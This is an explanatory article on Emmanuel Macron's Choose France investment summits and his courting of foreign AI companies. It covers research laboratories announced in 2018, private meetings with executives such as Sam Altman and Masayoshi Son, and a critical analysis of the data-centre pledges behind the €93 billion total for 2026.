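# Emmanuel Macron's Choose France summits and his courting of foreign AI companies

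## How Macron courts foreign companies: the summit and the private meetings

Choose France is an annual investment summit that Emmanuel Macron, President of France since May 2017, launched in January 2018 to win factories, offices and laboratories that might otherwise go to another country. The heads of foreign companies come for a day, usually to the Palace of Versailles, to meet Macron, his ministers and the heads of French companies, and many announce planned investments in France. Artificial intelligence has been part of the summit since 2018, when Google, Facebook and others announced research laboratories. Since 2024 the larger sums have gone to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Macron has backed the summit with reforms of tax and labour law, and he also courts executives through private meetings and text messages.

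### The day at Versailles

Business France, the state agency that looks for foreign investors and helps them set up, counts more than 400 bilateral meetings a year at the summit (Business France, 2026). In these meetings, the investors discuss their plans with Macron, ministers or French business leaders. The 2026 programme also had round tables on electronics and on energy, another for some ten Chinese investors, and a visit to the Paris-Saclay research cluster for a dozen company heads. The French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2026* (2026) puts attendance on 1 June at more than 200 business leaders from some 50 countries, and reports that foreign companies opened their French sites to visitors in the days before.

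Companies and officials treat the date of the summit as a deadline. At the 2025 summit Macron announced that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn had begun preliminary talks with two French companies, Thales and Radiall, about a chip-assembly plant. The three laid the foundation stone near Bordeaux on 1 June 2026, the day of the next summit. That morning, in his *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son* (2026), Macron said that his method in recent months had been to announce things once they were certain. His standard had evidently been looser in 2025, when he announced talks that were still preliminary.

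Business France gives these totals for the nine editions:

| Year | Announcements | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | €2.1 billion |
| 2019 | 10 | €607 million |
| 2020 | 16 | €1.8 billion |
| 2021 | 22 | €3.6 billion |
| 2022 | 35 | €10.8 billion |
| 2023 | 28 | €13 billion |
| 2024 | 56 | €15 billion |
| 2025 | 53 | €40.8 billion |
| 2026 | 71 | €93 billion |

The 2026 figure is larger than the eight earlier ones combined, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank accounts for nearly half of it. All the figures are pledges, which companies may have announced before signing contracts or spending any money. The official figures also differ from those reported at the time. For 2022, Campus France's *Choose France Summit* listed 14 companies and €6.7 billion, while the official table now lists 35 announcements and €10.8 billion. For 2025, Profit's *Choose France summit secures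 €20 billion in new investments* (2025) reported that Macron had announced €20 billion in new investments and, separately, €20 billion for AI projects from a summit in Paris that February. The official total of €40.8 billion is about the sum of the two, so roughly half of it seems to have been public three months before the Versailles summit.

### What the state offers any investor

The reforms that Macron presents at Versailles apply to all businesses, French and foreign, including those whose chief executives do not attend. The largest is the cut in corporate tax from 33% to 25%, which the government phased in over five years. Since 2021 the state has also taken €10 billion a year less in "taxes on production", which businesses owe whether or not they make a profit.

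For a company that employs researchers, the research tax credit matters more. The state generally refunds 30% of eligible research spending. The scheme dates from 1983, and Macron's government enlarged it in 2018. Business France describes it as the most generous research subsidy of its kind in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and puts its average cost to the state at €7.5 billion a year.

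The changes to labour law address a long-standing complaint from foreign employers that they could not predict the cost of a dismissal in France. The law now limits compensation for unfair dismissal and gives employees one year to challenge the decision. Employers can also cut jobs through collective agreements without the formal procedure for mass dismissals. Business France adds that employment tribunal cases fell by 36% between 2015 and 2024, though it credits this to a reform of August 2015, when Macron was still economy minister.

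France also offers investors the support of Business France, whose staff work with them from the first contact to the finished project. Many of these projects become public at the summit.

### The meetings with AI executives

Macron began courting AI companies in private much more actively in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 23 May he met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Rose and Hummel noted in their Reuters report on the meeting that no European company was then among the leaders in generative AI. The Élysée, the president's office, said the two men would discuss France and Europe's place in the global AI race, "the next steps in the journey of OpenAI", and regulation that would protect users and democracy while leaving room for innovation. The European Union was drafting its AI Act at the time.

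Altman was touring Europe partly to find a place for an office, and he said in Warsaw that same day that he wanted "a research and engineering office in Europe, not a regulatory one". He would judge each city by its "talent density", and he considered Poland an interesting candidate, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Altman in Europe to Scout Future Office* (2023). Earlier in the week he had seemed to hint that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, but in Paris he told journalists he had no such intention, as eNCA's *OpenAI chief seeks to calm fears on job losses* reported. Three days after the meeting, Altman described it to an audience at Station F, a Paris start-up campus. An attendee's transcript, adnanelhb's *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman* (2023), records him saying that he and Macron talked about balancing protections against the freedom to develop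 the technology, and about how France could become a critical part of its success.

OpenAI chose London and then Dublin for offices before Paris, as Sifted's *OpenAI gets cosy with Paris* (2024) recounts. Its first recruit in Paris, in May 2024, was Julie Lavet, whose job was lobbying, which was close to the kind of presence Altman had said he did not want. In November 2024, eighteen months after Altman's meeting with Macron, the company announced that it had opened a Paris office, its first in continental Europe. In *OpenAI en France*, OpenAI (2024) attributed the choice to the quick adoption of AI in France, by the drug company Sanofi among others, and to its wish to work closely with French businesses, developers and the government. It did not mention the meeting with Macron. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, took the opening as proof of France's attractiveness. Sifted's reporter wrote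 that Paris had become more important in AI since Altman's tour because of the rapid rise of Mistral AI, a Paris company that competes with OpenAI. The meeting with Macron may have helped bring the office to Paris, but nothing on record shows that it did.

On 8 June 2023 Macron held a larger meeting at the Élysée. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta (Facebook's parent company), and Joëlle Barral, an engineering director at Google Research, joined French founders and executives, including Arthur Mensch, who had left Google's laboratory DeepMind to co-found Mistral, and Laurent Daudet of the AI company LightOn. The finance and digital ministers also attended. The group discussed France's standing in the AI race, the technology's effects on society and the coming AI Act, while Macron mostly listened. The meeting was private, and this account comes from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's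 *Macron Polishes France’s AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023). Macron was seeking advice from American companies together with French start-ups that hoped to take business from them.

Six days later Macron spoke at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, where Mensch asked him how France and Europe would create European champions and warned that regulation could get in the way. "We're going to invest like crazy," Macron said of AI in a sixteen-minute answer, as translated by Vanham and Gordon (2023) in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*. French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023) reports that he recalled the €1.5 billion AI strategy of 2018 and described France as well placed on the continent, a little behind Britain, with the United States and China moving much faster than either. Tech Monitor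 recorded him saying at the same fair that the worst outcome would be a Europe that invested less than those two countries and regulated more. An American executive could have taken this as a promise of lighter regulation as well as investment.

At a joint appearance with Macron on 1 June 2026, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, described how Macron had courted him (*President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris*, 2026). They had met in Japan at the beginning of April, during Macron's state visit. Macron asked whether Son could do something in France with French electricity, and Son answered that he could build AI data centres if France had the power. Macron then asked whether he could act quickly, because the summit was only two months away. Son offered to try for 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity (the electrical power the buildings can draw) and later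 raised this to 5 in an exchange of text messages. SoftBank's staff and French officials looked for sites together, and by the summit the company had a plan worth up to €75 billion. Macron gave the same account and called his question about speed a challenge.

Son had received plenty of such proposals from company leaders. Berthelot (2026) reports in *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* that an approach by a head of state was new enough to intrigue him, and that he began to study the matter seriously. Macron could also do more for him than for Altman. OpenAI wanted engineers and tolerable rules, but Brussels set the rules. Son needed electricity and land with a grid connection, which French officials could help find within weeks, and Macron made him a specific request with a date attached.

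Macron has since personally invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the summit of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, which France hosted in June 2026. This was a different kind of favour, one that no investment agency could offer. OpenAI expected Altman to join the leaders' discussions, Quartz reported, and he had never attended the summit before.

### Whether the summit causes investment

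In his statement beside Son, Macron said that Choose France had helped to explain the country to the world, mobilise international investment and make France the most attractive country in Europe for seven years running. The last claim is based on a ranking by the accounting and consulting firm EY, which counts the foreign investment projects announced each year in 47 European countries. EY's *L’Europe à l’épreuve. La France à l’heure des choix* (2026) ranks France first for 2025, with 852 projects against 730 in the United Kingdom and 548 in Germany. But the French number fell by 17% from 1,025 in 2024, while the British number fell by 14%, the German by 10% and the European total by 7%.

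The longer series does not fit the claim well. The biggest jump, from 779 projects in 2016 to 1,019 in 2017, came before the first summit in January 2018, so the summit cannot have contributed to it. Macron's election and the reforms he had promised may have played a part. The number barely changed in 2018 (1,027), peaked at 1,259 in 2022 and has fallen every year since, while the sums announced at Versailles almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Projects by American companies, which include most of the large AI firms, fell from 248 in 2022 to 166 in 2025. Projects for research centres fell from 144 to 55 over the same years, though 55 was still the highest number in Europe.

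These figures do not refute Macron, because EY counts projects, while the summit's totals are in euros. A data centre costing several billion euros and a warehouse extension each count as one project, so a few enormous investments from the summit would barely change EY's count. EY's residual category, which includes data centres, did more than double in 2025. France has also held first place since 2019, the summit's second year, though Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 may have led some investors to choose France regardless of the summit.

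The kind of project that companies announce gives a stronger reason for doubt. By EY's count, 62% of the foreign investments in France in 2025 were extensions of the investor's existing sites. Such a company knows the country, has staff and customers there, and must expand near them. The 2026 summit list contains several plans of this sort, such as 45 new shops by the Spanish clothing chain Mango, whose largest foreign market is France. It also includes €35 million that the Spanish rocket company PLD Space was spending on its launch site in French Guiana over 2025 and 2026, a programme whose first year ended before the summit opened. A company that has already decided to invest loses little by waiting to announce it alongside the president, and the government gains a larger total. The total then measures the decisions that officials have gathered for that date, some of which would have been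 made anyway.

Executives told EY that France's main strengths are the size of its market (35%), its capacity for innovation (30%), and its infrastructure and low-carbon energy (27% each). When EY asked specifically about industrial investment, support from local and national authorities ranked ninth of thirteen factors. Macron has done more on tax than on anything else, but it is still among the main weaknesses the executives name, cited by 30%, behind economic conditions and political stability.

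Of the companies Macron courted, SoftBank is the one he most plausibly influenced. Son said he had previously invested mainly in the United States, Japan and the rest of Asia, and by Berthelot's account he began his serious review after Macron approached him. But in the interview summarised in Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank to spend €75bil on AI centres in France* (2026), Son cited France's position as an energy exporter as a key factor in the decision, and his first answer to Macron in April had been conditional on power. When Macron explained how two months had been enough, he first cited the electricity France had available, then the sites that local authorities and the grid operator had already prepared.

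## Winning research laboratories, and what became of them

The AI companies that Macron courted in 2018 wanted researchers, and their pledges were small compared with SoftBank's. Facebook and Google made theirs at the first Choose France summit on 22 January. Samsung, Fujitsu and Google's London-based DeepMind followed at the end of March, when Macron presented a national plan for AI.

### The announcements of January and March 2018

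Facebook had opened a Paris site of FAIR, its AI research laboratory, in June 2015, when Macron was still economy minister. The company said it chose Paris for the quality of French researchers (Facebook, 2015), and it had an agreement to work with Inria, the national research institute for computer science. At Versailles, Facebook promised to double the site's researchers from 30 to 60 and spend a further €10 million by 2022, according to Campus France's *Choose France*. *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the money would also raise the number of doctoral places from 10 to 40 and pay for servers and data for public institutions.

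Some accounts give Facebook's target as 100 researchers instead of 60. Synced's *France Pumps €1.5 Billion into AI in Bid to Catch Up* says Facebook would double its research scientists to 100 by 2022, while Kaufman (2018), in *Facebook, Google Pledge to Expand AI Investments in France*, says it would double a "50-person team". The larger figure probably includes the doctoral students, since 60 researchers and 40 students make 100, although nobody at the time set out that sum. The safer figure for researchers alone is 60.

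Google promised a laboratory for fundamental research, its third AI centre after those in California and Zurich. The company had had an office in Paris since 2004 and an engineering centre since 2011. It would now enlarge its headquarters there and increase the staff from 700 to 1,000, most of whom would not be AI researchers. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, had just met Macron. In a statement quoted in AFP's *Google to open AI research centre in Paris* (2018), he called France an ideal place for such a centre because of its achievements in science, art and academic life.

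On 28 March Samsung's president, Young Sohn, announced the company's third-largest AI research centre at a meeting with Macron. Samsung had about 15 researchers in France and would eventually employ more than 100, led by Luc Julia, a French engineer who helped invent Apple's voice assistant Siri. Fujitsu announced a European AI centre the same day. It would expand a small existing operation, work with Inria and bring all the company's researchers from elsewhere in Europe to France, AFP reported in *Samsung, Fujitsu pick France for new AI research centres* (2018).

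DeepMind followed on 29 March with a laboratory of about 15 researchers under Rémi Munos, a Frenchman already on its staff. Le Quotidien du Médecin lists a Google team of the same size in Paris, probably the same laboratory. It also lists IBM's promise to recruit 400 AI experts by 2020. Microsoft offered $30 million over three years, part of it for an AI school that had opened that month. Neither commitment counts as a new laboratory, since IBM was promising jobs and Microsoft mainly training.

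| Company | In France before 2018 | Promised in 2018 | New or enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | FAIR site with 30 researchers | 60 researchers, 40 doctoral places | Enlarged |
| Google | Office and engineering centre | A laboratory for fundamental AI research | New, in an existing office |
| DeepMind | No laboratory | About 15 researchers | New |
| Samsung | About 15 researchers | More than 100 researchers | Enlarged |
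| Fujitsu | A small research operation | A European AI centre, US$61 million over five years | Enlarged |

### Why the companies chose France

The March announcements accompanied a report by Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and member of parliament for Macron's party. The prime minister had commissioned the report the previous September. Villani wanted the state to double the pay of young researchers and engineers and triple the number of students specialising in AI within three years, according to Inquirer Technology's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018). He also urged the state to focus on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. In the report's summary, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), Mission Villani doubts that Europe needs a "European Google" to find its place in AI and calls for a model of its own.

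Macron presented his plan at the Collège de France on 29 March. It provided €1.5 billion of public money over five years, and he expected another €500 million from private sources. He said France had the talent and excellent training in mathematics and computer science. In the translation given by Campus France's *Artificial intelligence*, he added that France attracted people partly because "we are cheaper than many others", but risked running out of talent sooner. This was a danger in his own policy, because if foreign companies came for plentiful, inexpensive researchers, each new laboratory would make those researchers scarcer unless France trained more.

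The companies gave similar reasons. Samsung's president praised French mathematics and physics, and Munos cited the number of university laboratories, engineering schools and public research centres around Paris, as SiliconANGLE's *Google’s DeepMind opens new AI lab in Paris* (2018) reports. The state had paid for most of the graduates' training, and the research tax credit then made them cheaper to employ.

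A site in Paris also let a company hire people who did not want to leave France, or who wanted to return. Munos had been a research director at Inria before he joined DeepMind. Google's first prominent recruit was Cordelia Schmid, a leading specialist in computer vision, who split her time between Google and her existing post at Inria. The government encouraged such arrangements. Under the 2018 strategy, the Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation planned to let public researchers spend half their time on private projects, up from a limit of one fifth.

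Macron's influence is easier to see in the timing of the announcements than in the choice of country. Five companies announced laboratories within ten weeks, all at his events or on the eve of one, and two of the announcements resulted directly from meetings with him. But Facebook had chosen Paris three years earlier for the same researchers, and Samsung and Fujitsu already employed some. His attention may have affected how far they expanded.

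### What became of the promises

Google moved fastest. Its laboratory was open by September 2018, according to 9to5Google's *Google opens French AI research center, bigger offices as Alphabet expands Jigsaw* (2018). In February 2024 the company opened a larger AI centre in Paris for about 300 researchers and engineers. DeepMind's laboratory became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team. Julia, the head of Samsung's French laboratory, left for the carmaker Renault in 2021.

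Facebook carried out part of its promise within six months. Facebook (2018) reported that by July 2018 it had increased its doctoral places in Paris from 15 to 40 and paid for ten servers for public institutions. The January reports had put the starting number of places at 10.

In November 2026 Facebook's parent, Meta, was completing an agreement under which about 100 of its 300 employees in France would leave, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). Meta had announced in April that it would cut 10% of its staff worldwide and redirect its resources to AI. The 300 include people who work outside research, so it is unclear from the plan how many researchers will leave. The agreement relies on Macron's labour reform, which he had promoted to foreign employers as a reason to come to France, but which has also made it easier for them to leave.

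The government's records are a poor guide to whether companies kept their promises. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found that officials had announced varying figures for private funding in the first phase of the AI plan (2018 to 2022) without a rigorous method behind them. The auditors could not establish a reliable figure themselves, and officials had gradually stopped tracking the plan's indicators. The €500 million that Macron expected from private sources therefore cannot be checked against the state's accounts.

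The audit court describes France in 2025 as Europe's leading host of research and decision-making centres for the world's main AI companies. This suggests that the 2018 policy outlasted its first announcements, although the category combines laboratories with management offices and includes companies that arrived later.

The state did less well with its own part of the plan, committing less than €1.3 billion of the roughly €1.5 billion intended for the first phase. Research received €588 million, more than the €445 million planned. The money paid for four university-based AI institutes with 150 research chairs, and the plan as a whole supported about 300 doctoral contracts. But the state committed none of the €128 million set aside for higher education below the doctorate, the part of the plan most directly aimed at the shortage that Macron had warned of. The new institutes did do some teaching,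 and Inria estimates that they and their partners trained more than 13,000 people a year.

Few researchers came from abroad to fill the gap either. Only about a dozen of the 150 chairs (8%) were international. The Cour des comptes judged that recruitment from other countries had fallen short of the plan's ambitions, including under a scheme for researchers that, like the investment summit, is called Choose France. People involved blamed the lack of help with settling in and uncompetitive salaries, which a foreign company in the same city could beat.

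### Who gained from the laboratories

The case against the laboratories starts from that difference in pay. The public trains a mathematician for a decade, and an American company then hires her at a salary no university can match. She stops teaching, or teaches less, and products based on her work earn money for shareholders elsewhere. Such fears were common when the Villani report came out. Technologist's *France leads a new revolution* described European research centres as being bled dry while large technology companies bought up talent and start-ups, though the fear was mainly that people would leave for Silicon Valley. A researcher who joins FAIR in Paris at least stays in the country, pays tax there and can still work with former colleagues, but her public laboratory has the same vacancy as if she had moved abroad.

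Facebook, Samsung and DeepMind together promised about 130 additional researchers, while the ministry counted more than 5,000 people in AI research in France in 2018. It also counted 1,054 doctorates over the previous four years, or about 260 a year. If a doctorate takes three years, Facebook's 40 doctoral places would account for about 13 a year, or one in twenty. The companies wanted machine learning specialists with strong publication records, and losing a few of them could seriously weaken a university department, even though the overall loss was modest.

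The companies replied that they gave a lot back. Facebook said it was paying millions to the institutions it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising funds and more with their students. In *Investing in France's AI Ecosystem* (Bousquet, 2018), Google promised that its Paris teams would publish their results and release code. It was also paying for a chair at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school, and for doctoral and postdoctoral work with no conditions attached. One of its grants went to a project on training neural networks led by Francis Bach of Inria and Alexandre d'Aspremont of the national research centre CNRS, both of whom stayed in public research.

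Open publication partly answers the complaint that the results went abroad, because a French start-up can read a paper as easily as a Californian company can. However, the start-up would find it harder to get the computers used for the work or the researchers' practical knowledge. The promise to publish was also voluntary, and a company can withdraw it when a result becomes valuable.

Joint doctorates are a more certain benefit. Under France's CIFRE scheme, a company employs the student with a state subsidy while a public laboratory supervises the thesis. The student gets a salary and access to the company's machines, and the university stays involved in the research. But the company has a large say in the thesis subject and the first chance to hire the graduate.

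Defenders of the laboratories now point above all to Mistral AI, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in Paris in the spring of 2023. Mensch had written his doctorate at Inria and then joined DeepMind in Paris, where he helped work out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the size of a language model and the amount of training text. Lample and Lacroix came from FAIR in Paris, where they had worked on LLaMA, the language models that Meta released that February. Lample had also written his doctorate at FAIR under the joint scheme. All three had recently built large models at foreign-owned laboratories, and they used that experience to start a French competitor.

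They would have struggled to get that experience in a public laboratory. France's public supercomputer for AI, Jean Zay, opened in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), against 200 for the American machine Summit. The state enlarged it several times, but each time researchers asked for more computing time than it could provide. The international BigScience project used Jean Zay to help produce a large language model, Bloom. The Cour des comptes considers Bloom a scientific success comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, but says that nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT because the project lacked the strong direction needed to attract companies and enough money. Mistral's founders had both investors and expertise, so comparing Mistral with Bloom does not show which of these made the difference.

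Mistral is also weaker evidence for the value of Macron's policy than for the value of the laboratories. Two of its three founders came from a site that Facebook opened before he was president, and only Mensch came from one of the laboratories announced in 2018. Without DeepMind in Paris, Mensch might have gone to London, stayed at Inria or started a company sooner. One company's success is also not evidence about the researchers who passed through the same laboratories and then moved to California, or about the students a departing professor would have taught. To settle the dispute, a study would have to follow all of them and compare them with similar researchers who stayed in public posts.

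Yann LeCun's new company is harder to credit to the laboratories. LeCun, a Frenchman who had long worked in New York, founded FAIR and dined with Macron on the eve of the March 2018 speech. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, with its headquarters in Paris, to develop AI that learns how the physical world behaves. He had come to disagree with Meta's focus on large language models, which he regards as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so Meta's change of direction explains his departure better than anything France did. The researchers FAIR and its rivals had gathered in Paris gave him a reason to build the company there, but so did his nationality, and he had helped bring many of those researchers together himself.

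## Winning data-centre investment, and checking what is delivered

The large data-centre pledges began at Versailles in May 2024, when Microsoft promised €4 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure, its biggest investment in its 41 years in France. It said it would enlarge its data centres around Paris and Marseille, plan a new campus near Mulhouse in Alsace, and bring in up to 25,000 of the most advanced AI chips by the end of 2025. It also promised to train a million people and support 2,500 start-ups by 2027. Some of this help would be slight. Microsoft's programme at Station F would take 90 start-ups over three years, in two groups of 15 a year, and most of the others would get workshops around the country. The training included short online modules for job seekers.

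Amazon announced €1.2 billion at the same summit. AI and data centres accounted for about €7 billion of that year's €15 billion, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *8e édition du Sommet* (2025). Microsoft's deadline for the chips has since passed, but the government's progress figures start with the 2025 pledges, so they don't show how many Microsoft installed.

### From €7 billion to €93 billion

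In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI over the coming years, most of it for infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates promised up to €50 billion of this under an agreement with France, and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield promised €20 billion. The French Foreign Ministry later described the whole €109 billion as investment "intentions".

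Three months later at Versailles, some of these intentions reappeared as projects with a place and a date. The ministry says that three investments worth €20.8 billion, just over half the 2025 total, turned promises from the AI summit into firm plans. It does not list the three together, but they can be identified from the amounts. Brookfield put more than €10 billion into a campus at Cambrai, in the north. The Emirati fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia planned a campus near Paris, with a first phase of €8.5 billion. The American company Digital Realty confirmed €2.3 billion for sites in Marseille and near Paris. Adding the February and May totals would count all three investments twice.

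SoftBank's 2026 plan was larger than all the investment announced at the previous summit. SoftBank Group (2026) announced an initial €45 billion for 3.1 GW of data-centre capacity in the Hauts-de-France region by 2031, at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain. Further sites around the country would bring the total to 5 GW and up to €75 billion. Son had floated an even larger sum, as much as $100 billion (about €87 billion), according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026).

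### What France offers a data centre

Macron's main selling point to these companies is France's electricity supply. In 2024, France exported 90 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, and 95% of its production was low-carbon, mostly from nuclear power stations. Each kilowatt-hour produced emitted about 21 grams of carbon dioxide, compared with a European average of 292 grams in 2023. EDF, the state-owned power company, aims to sell electricity from its existing reactors at an average of about €70 per megawatt-hour over 15 years, before taxes and grid charges.

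Large data centres can also get a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour if they meet environmental and other conditions, and a discount of €5.70 per megawatt-hour on grid charges if they draw power steadily from the high-voltage network. A 1 GW site running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the two reductions together could save it about €140 million a year.

The surplus is large but limited. SoftBank's 5 GW would use about 44 TWh a year at full power, nearly half of 2024's net exports. Data centres rarely draw all the power they have reserved, but they also need power on winter evenings, when French homes use the most. Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026) reports that the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, expects data centres to use up to 117 TWh in 2050. The government expects production to grow by 2% a year.

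A developer also needs a connection to the grid. Loupia (2026) reported in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* that this can take nine years in the most congested parts of the Paris region, longer than getting the permits and putting up the building. The grid operator RTE therefore designed a fast-track connection for sites that need between 400 MW and 1 GW, and the energy regulator approved it in May 2025. The government looks for a site with enough land, willing local authorities and a grid that RTE has found can supply it quickly. It can reserve the power before anyone has taken the land. The landowner then picks a developer, who receives the reserved power with the site. The developer gives RTE technical and financial guarantees, and RTE in return guarantees a connection in about three to four years.

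Officials have looked for smaller sites too. They had 35 to offer in February 2025, 65 in May and 63 in 2026. Only ten of the 65 could take a project of more than 250 MW, and about half were for projects of 50 MW or less. The government keeps the list confidential, so outsiders cannot check which sites developers have taken.

Since the Act of 26 May 2026, which came six days before the Versailles summit, large data centres can also become projects of major national interest. The state can amend local planning documents for these projects itself, and it can issue the building permit if the local authority agrees. It can also give them priority for a grid connection and make it easier for them to obtain an exemption from the rules on protected species. The environment agency Ademe counted more than 350 data centres in France, according to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data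 centers ?* (2026), but the government considers this too few for digital sovereignty.

### Taking apart the €93 billion

Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, described Macron's AI pitch as built on "other people's billions". Judging a pledge means first checking whether the money is new and whether a contract binds the company to spend it or the company has only named a maximum. The next step is to check how far the project has progressed, including whether it has a site, a grid connection, a building permit, finance and a customer for the computing.

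The official list for 2026, in Business France's *9th Summit* (2026), has six large data-centre pledges:

| Investor | Amount that fits the €93 billion | Capacity | Permanent jobs | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | 900 | Dunkirk, Bosquel, Bouchain |
| Brookfield | €10 billion | 700 MW at Escaudain | 2,400, all indirect | Cambrai, Escaudain |
| Nebius | €8 billion | 240 MW | 120 | Béthune |
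| MGX and Bpifrance | €7.5 billion | Not stated for this site | 700 | Not yet chosen |
| Verne and Ardian | Up to €5 billion | 500 MW | 330 | Paris region |
| Phoenix Group | Up to €4 billion | About 500 MW | 500 to 600, some indirect | Lyon region for the first 18 MW |

With €2 billion from the American software company Salesforce, these come to €81.5 billion. Adding the other amounts listed gives about €92.9 billion, almost exactly the official total. The totals match only if SoftBank counts for €45 billion and Brookfield for €10 billion, so the government seems to have left out SoftBank's possible further €30 billion and the €20 billion that Brookfield had promised in February 2025. SoftBank's statement supports this, since it describes only the first phase as part of the summit.

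In *Choose France 2026*, published by the French AI news site ActuIA, Nachez (2026) read the €93 billion total differently, as a sum of maximum scenarios, and called SoftBank's €45 billion a firm contractual commitment. The description of the total fits the smaller pledges. For example, the total seems to include Phoenix's full €4 billion, although Phoenix has described a first phase of just over €100 million. The description does not fit SoftBank's pledge, the largest, because counting its maximum would have brought the total to about €123 billion. The government also seems to have counted only some €400 million for Amazon's logistics sites, although the company had announced a €15 billion plan for France a few weeks earlier.

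The word "contractual" is doubtful too. SoftBank Group refers to a commitment and plans but mentions no contract obliging it to spend €45 billion. Nachez himself lists the SoftBank pledge as conditional in a later table. The €45 billion is better understood as the part of the plan with named sites and a target date.

Some press reports gave a higher figure than the government. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, put the AI pledges alone above €110 billion and their capacity at about 10 GW. The two totals are compatible, because counting SoftBank at its maximum of €75 billion raises the government's €81.5 billion to €111.5 billion. The capacity is also close to the sum of the companies' targets: 5 GW for SoftBank, 3 GW for MGX and its partners, and just under 2 GW for the rest. But MGX's 3 GW includes the 1.4 GW campus near Paris it had announced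 the year before.

Brookfield's extra €10 billion is not entirely new. Its data-centre company Data4 will build the campus at Escaudain, near Valenciennes, for €5 billion. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* notes that Data4 had unveiled the project at the end of 2025. At Versailles in May 2025, Brookfield had already mentioned two sites in northern France besides Cambrai. The money may be additional, but the government had been preparing Escaudain for a very large data centre for at least a year.

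The amounts also cover different things. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, would spend about €33 million per megawatt, SoftBank €14.5 million and Data4 at Escaudain €7 million. Nebius will sell computing from its own machines, so its figure probably includes the chips, which cost far more than the building around them. Data4 mostly provides space, power and cooling for machines its customers own. The same difference may explain why the published costs of Cambrai and Escaudain, more than €10 billion and €5 billion, fall well short of the €30 billion that Brookfield says it may spend on the two.

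By the other tests, SoftBank's first phase has made good progress on land but much less on money. SoftBank has named three places, and SoftBank Group (2026) said that its joint venture with the French company Sesterce had won the right to develop the 1 GW site at Bosquel, where the state had already asked RTE for a fast-track connection. But it had named no main customers and published no prices, according to TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France*, and it was still raising capital for its AI spending. A data centre without customers has no income to repay its lenders, so the lack of customers matters more for the later phases than the supply of land does.

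### Investment and jobs

SoftBank expects the first phase to provide about 900 permanent jobs, or one for every €50 million of investment. SoftBank and the French company Schneider Electric also plan a factory cluster for data-centre parts at Dunkirk, which would employ another 350 people and bring SoftBank's figure down to €36 million per job. For Nebius the figure is about €67 million. Amazon's four logistics sites would create more than 3,000 permanent jobs for just over €400 million, or about €130,000 per job.

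Building the three SoftBank sites would employ about 8,600 people, though only for some years. At Bosquel, the joint venture has promised a community centre for residents and a €10 million fund to encourage local companies, schools and associations to use AI. The fund is about one euro for every €4,500 of SoftBank's first phase, which also covers two other places.

Defenders can fairly reply that job numbers are the wrong measure, because data centres also provide computing to other businesses and pay for electricity. Business France argues that they give nuclear and renewable producers a steady customer, which helps to pay for new production. But they can also take grid capacity from factories that employ far more people. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports the Shift Project's warning that data centres' grid reservations compete with industrial projects to replace fossil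 fuels with electricity. Whether the benefits outweigh this harm depends partly on how many reservations become working data centres, because a project that holds capacity without using it buys no electricity and still keeps factories waiting.

### What the companies had delivered by late 2026

Of the 13 companies that announced data centres at the 2025 summits, 11 had secured at least one site by June 2026. This is progress for plans that were only intentions sixteen months earlier, but the measure is generous because it includes companies that promised several campuses and secured only one site, and a secured site may still be undeveloped. In January the French Economy Ministry's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) counted 26 of the 63 official sites as taken by a developer.

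The government's figures for secured power are harder to follow. Business France credits developers with 6 GW on one page of its press kit and, a few pages later, gives 15 GW for data-centre projects since the end of 2025, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is close to one from the French Economy Ministry, which said in January that developers were seeking 28.6 GW, of which 5.8 GW had both a site and connection commitments.

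The higher figure probably covers all the grid power that data-centre projects had reserved, whether or not they had land. Breizh-Info reports that The Shift Project's count of reservations rose from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026. Some of these projects may never go ahead. The Institut Paris Region, the Paris area's planning agency, has warned that such "phantom projects" can clog RTE's queue, according to Loupia. The 6 GW figure is therefore the better guide to what companies are likely to build, though it is not a count of data centres in operation.

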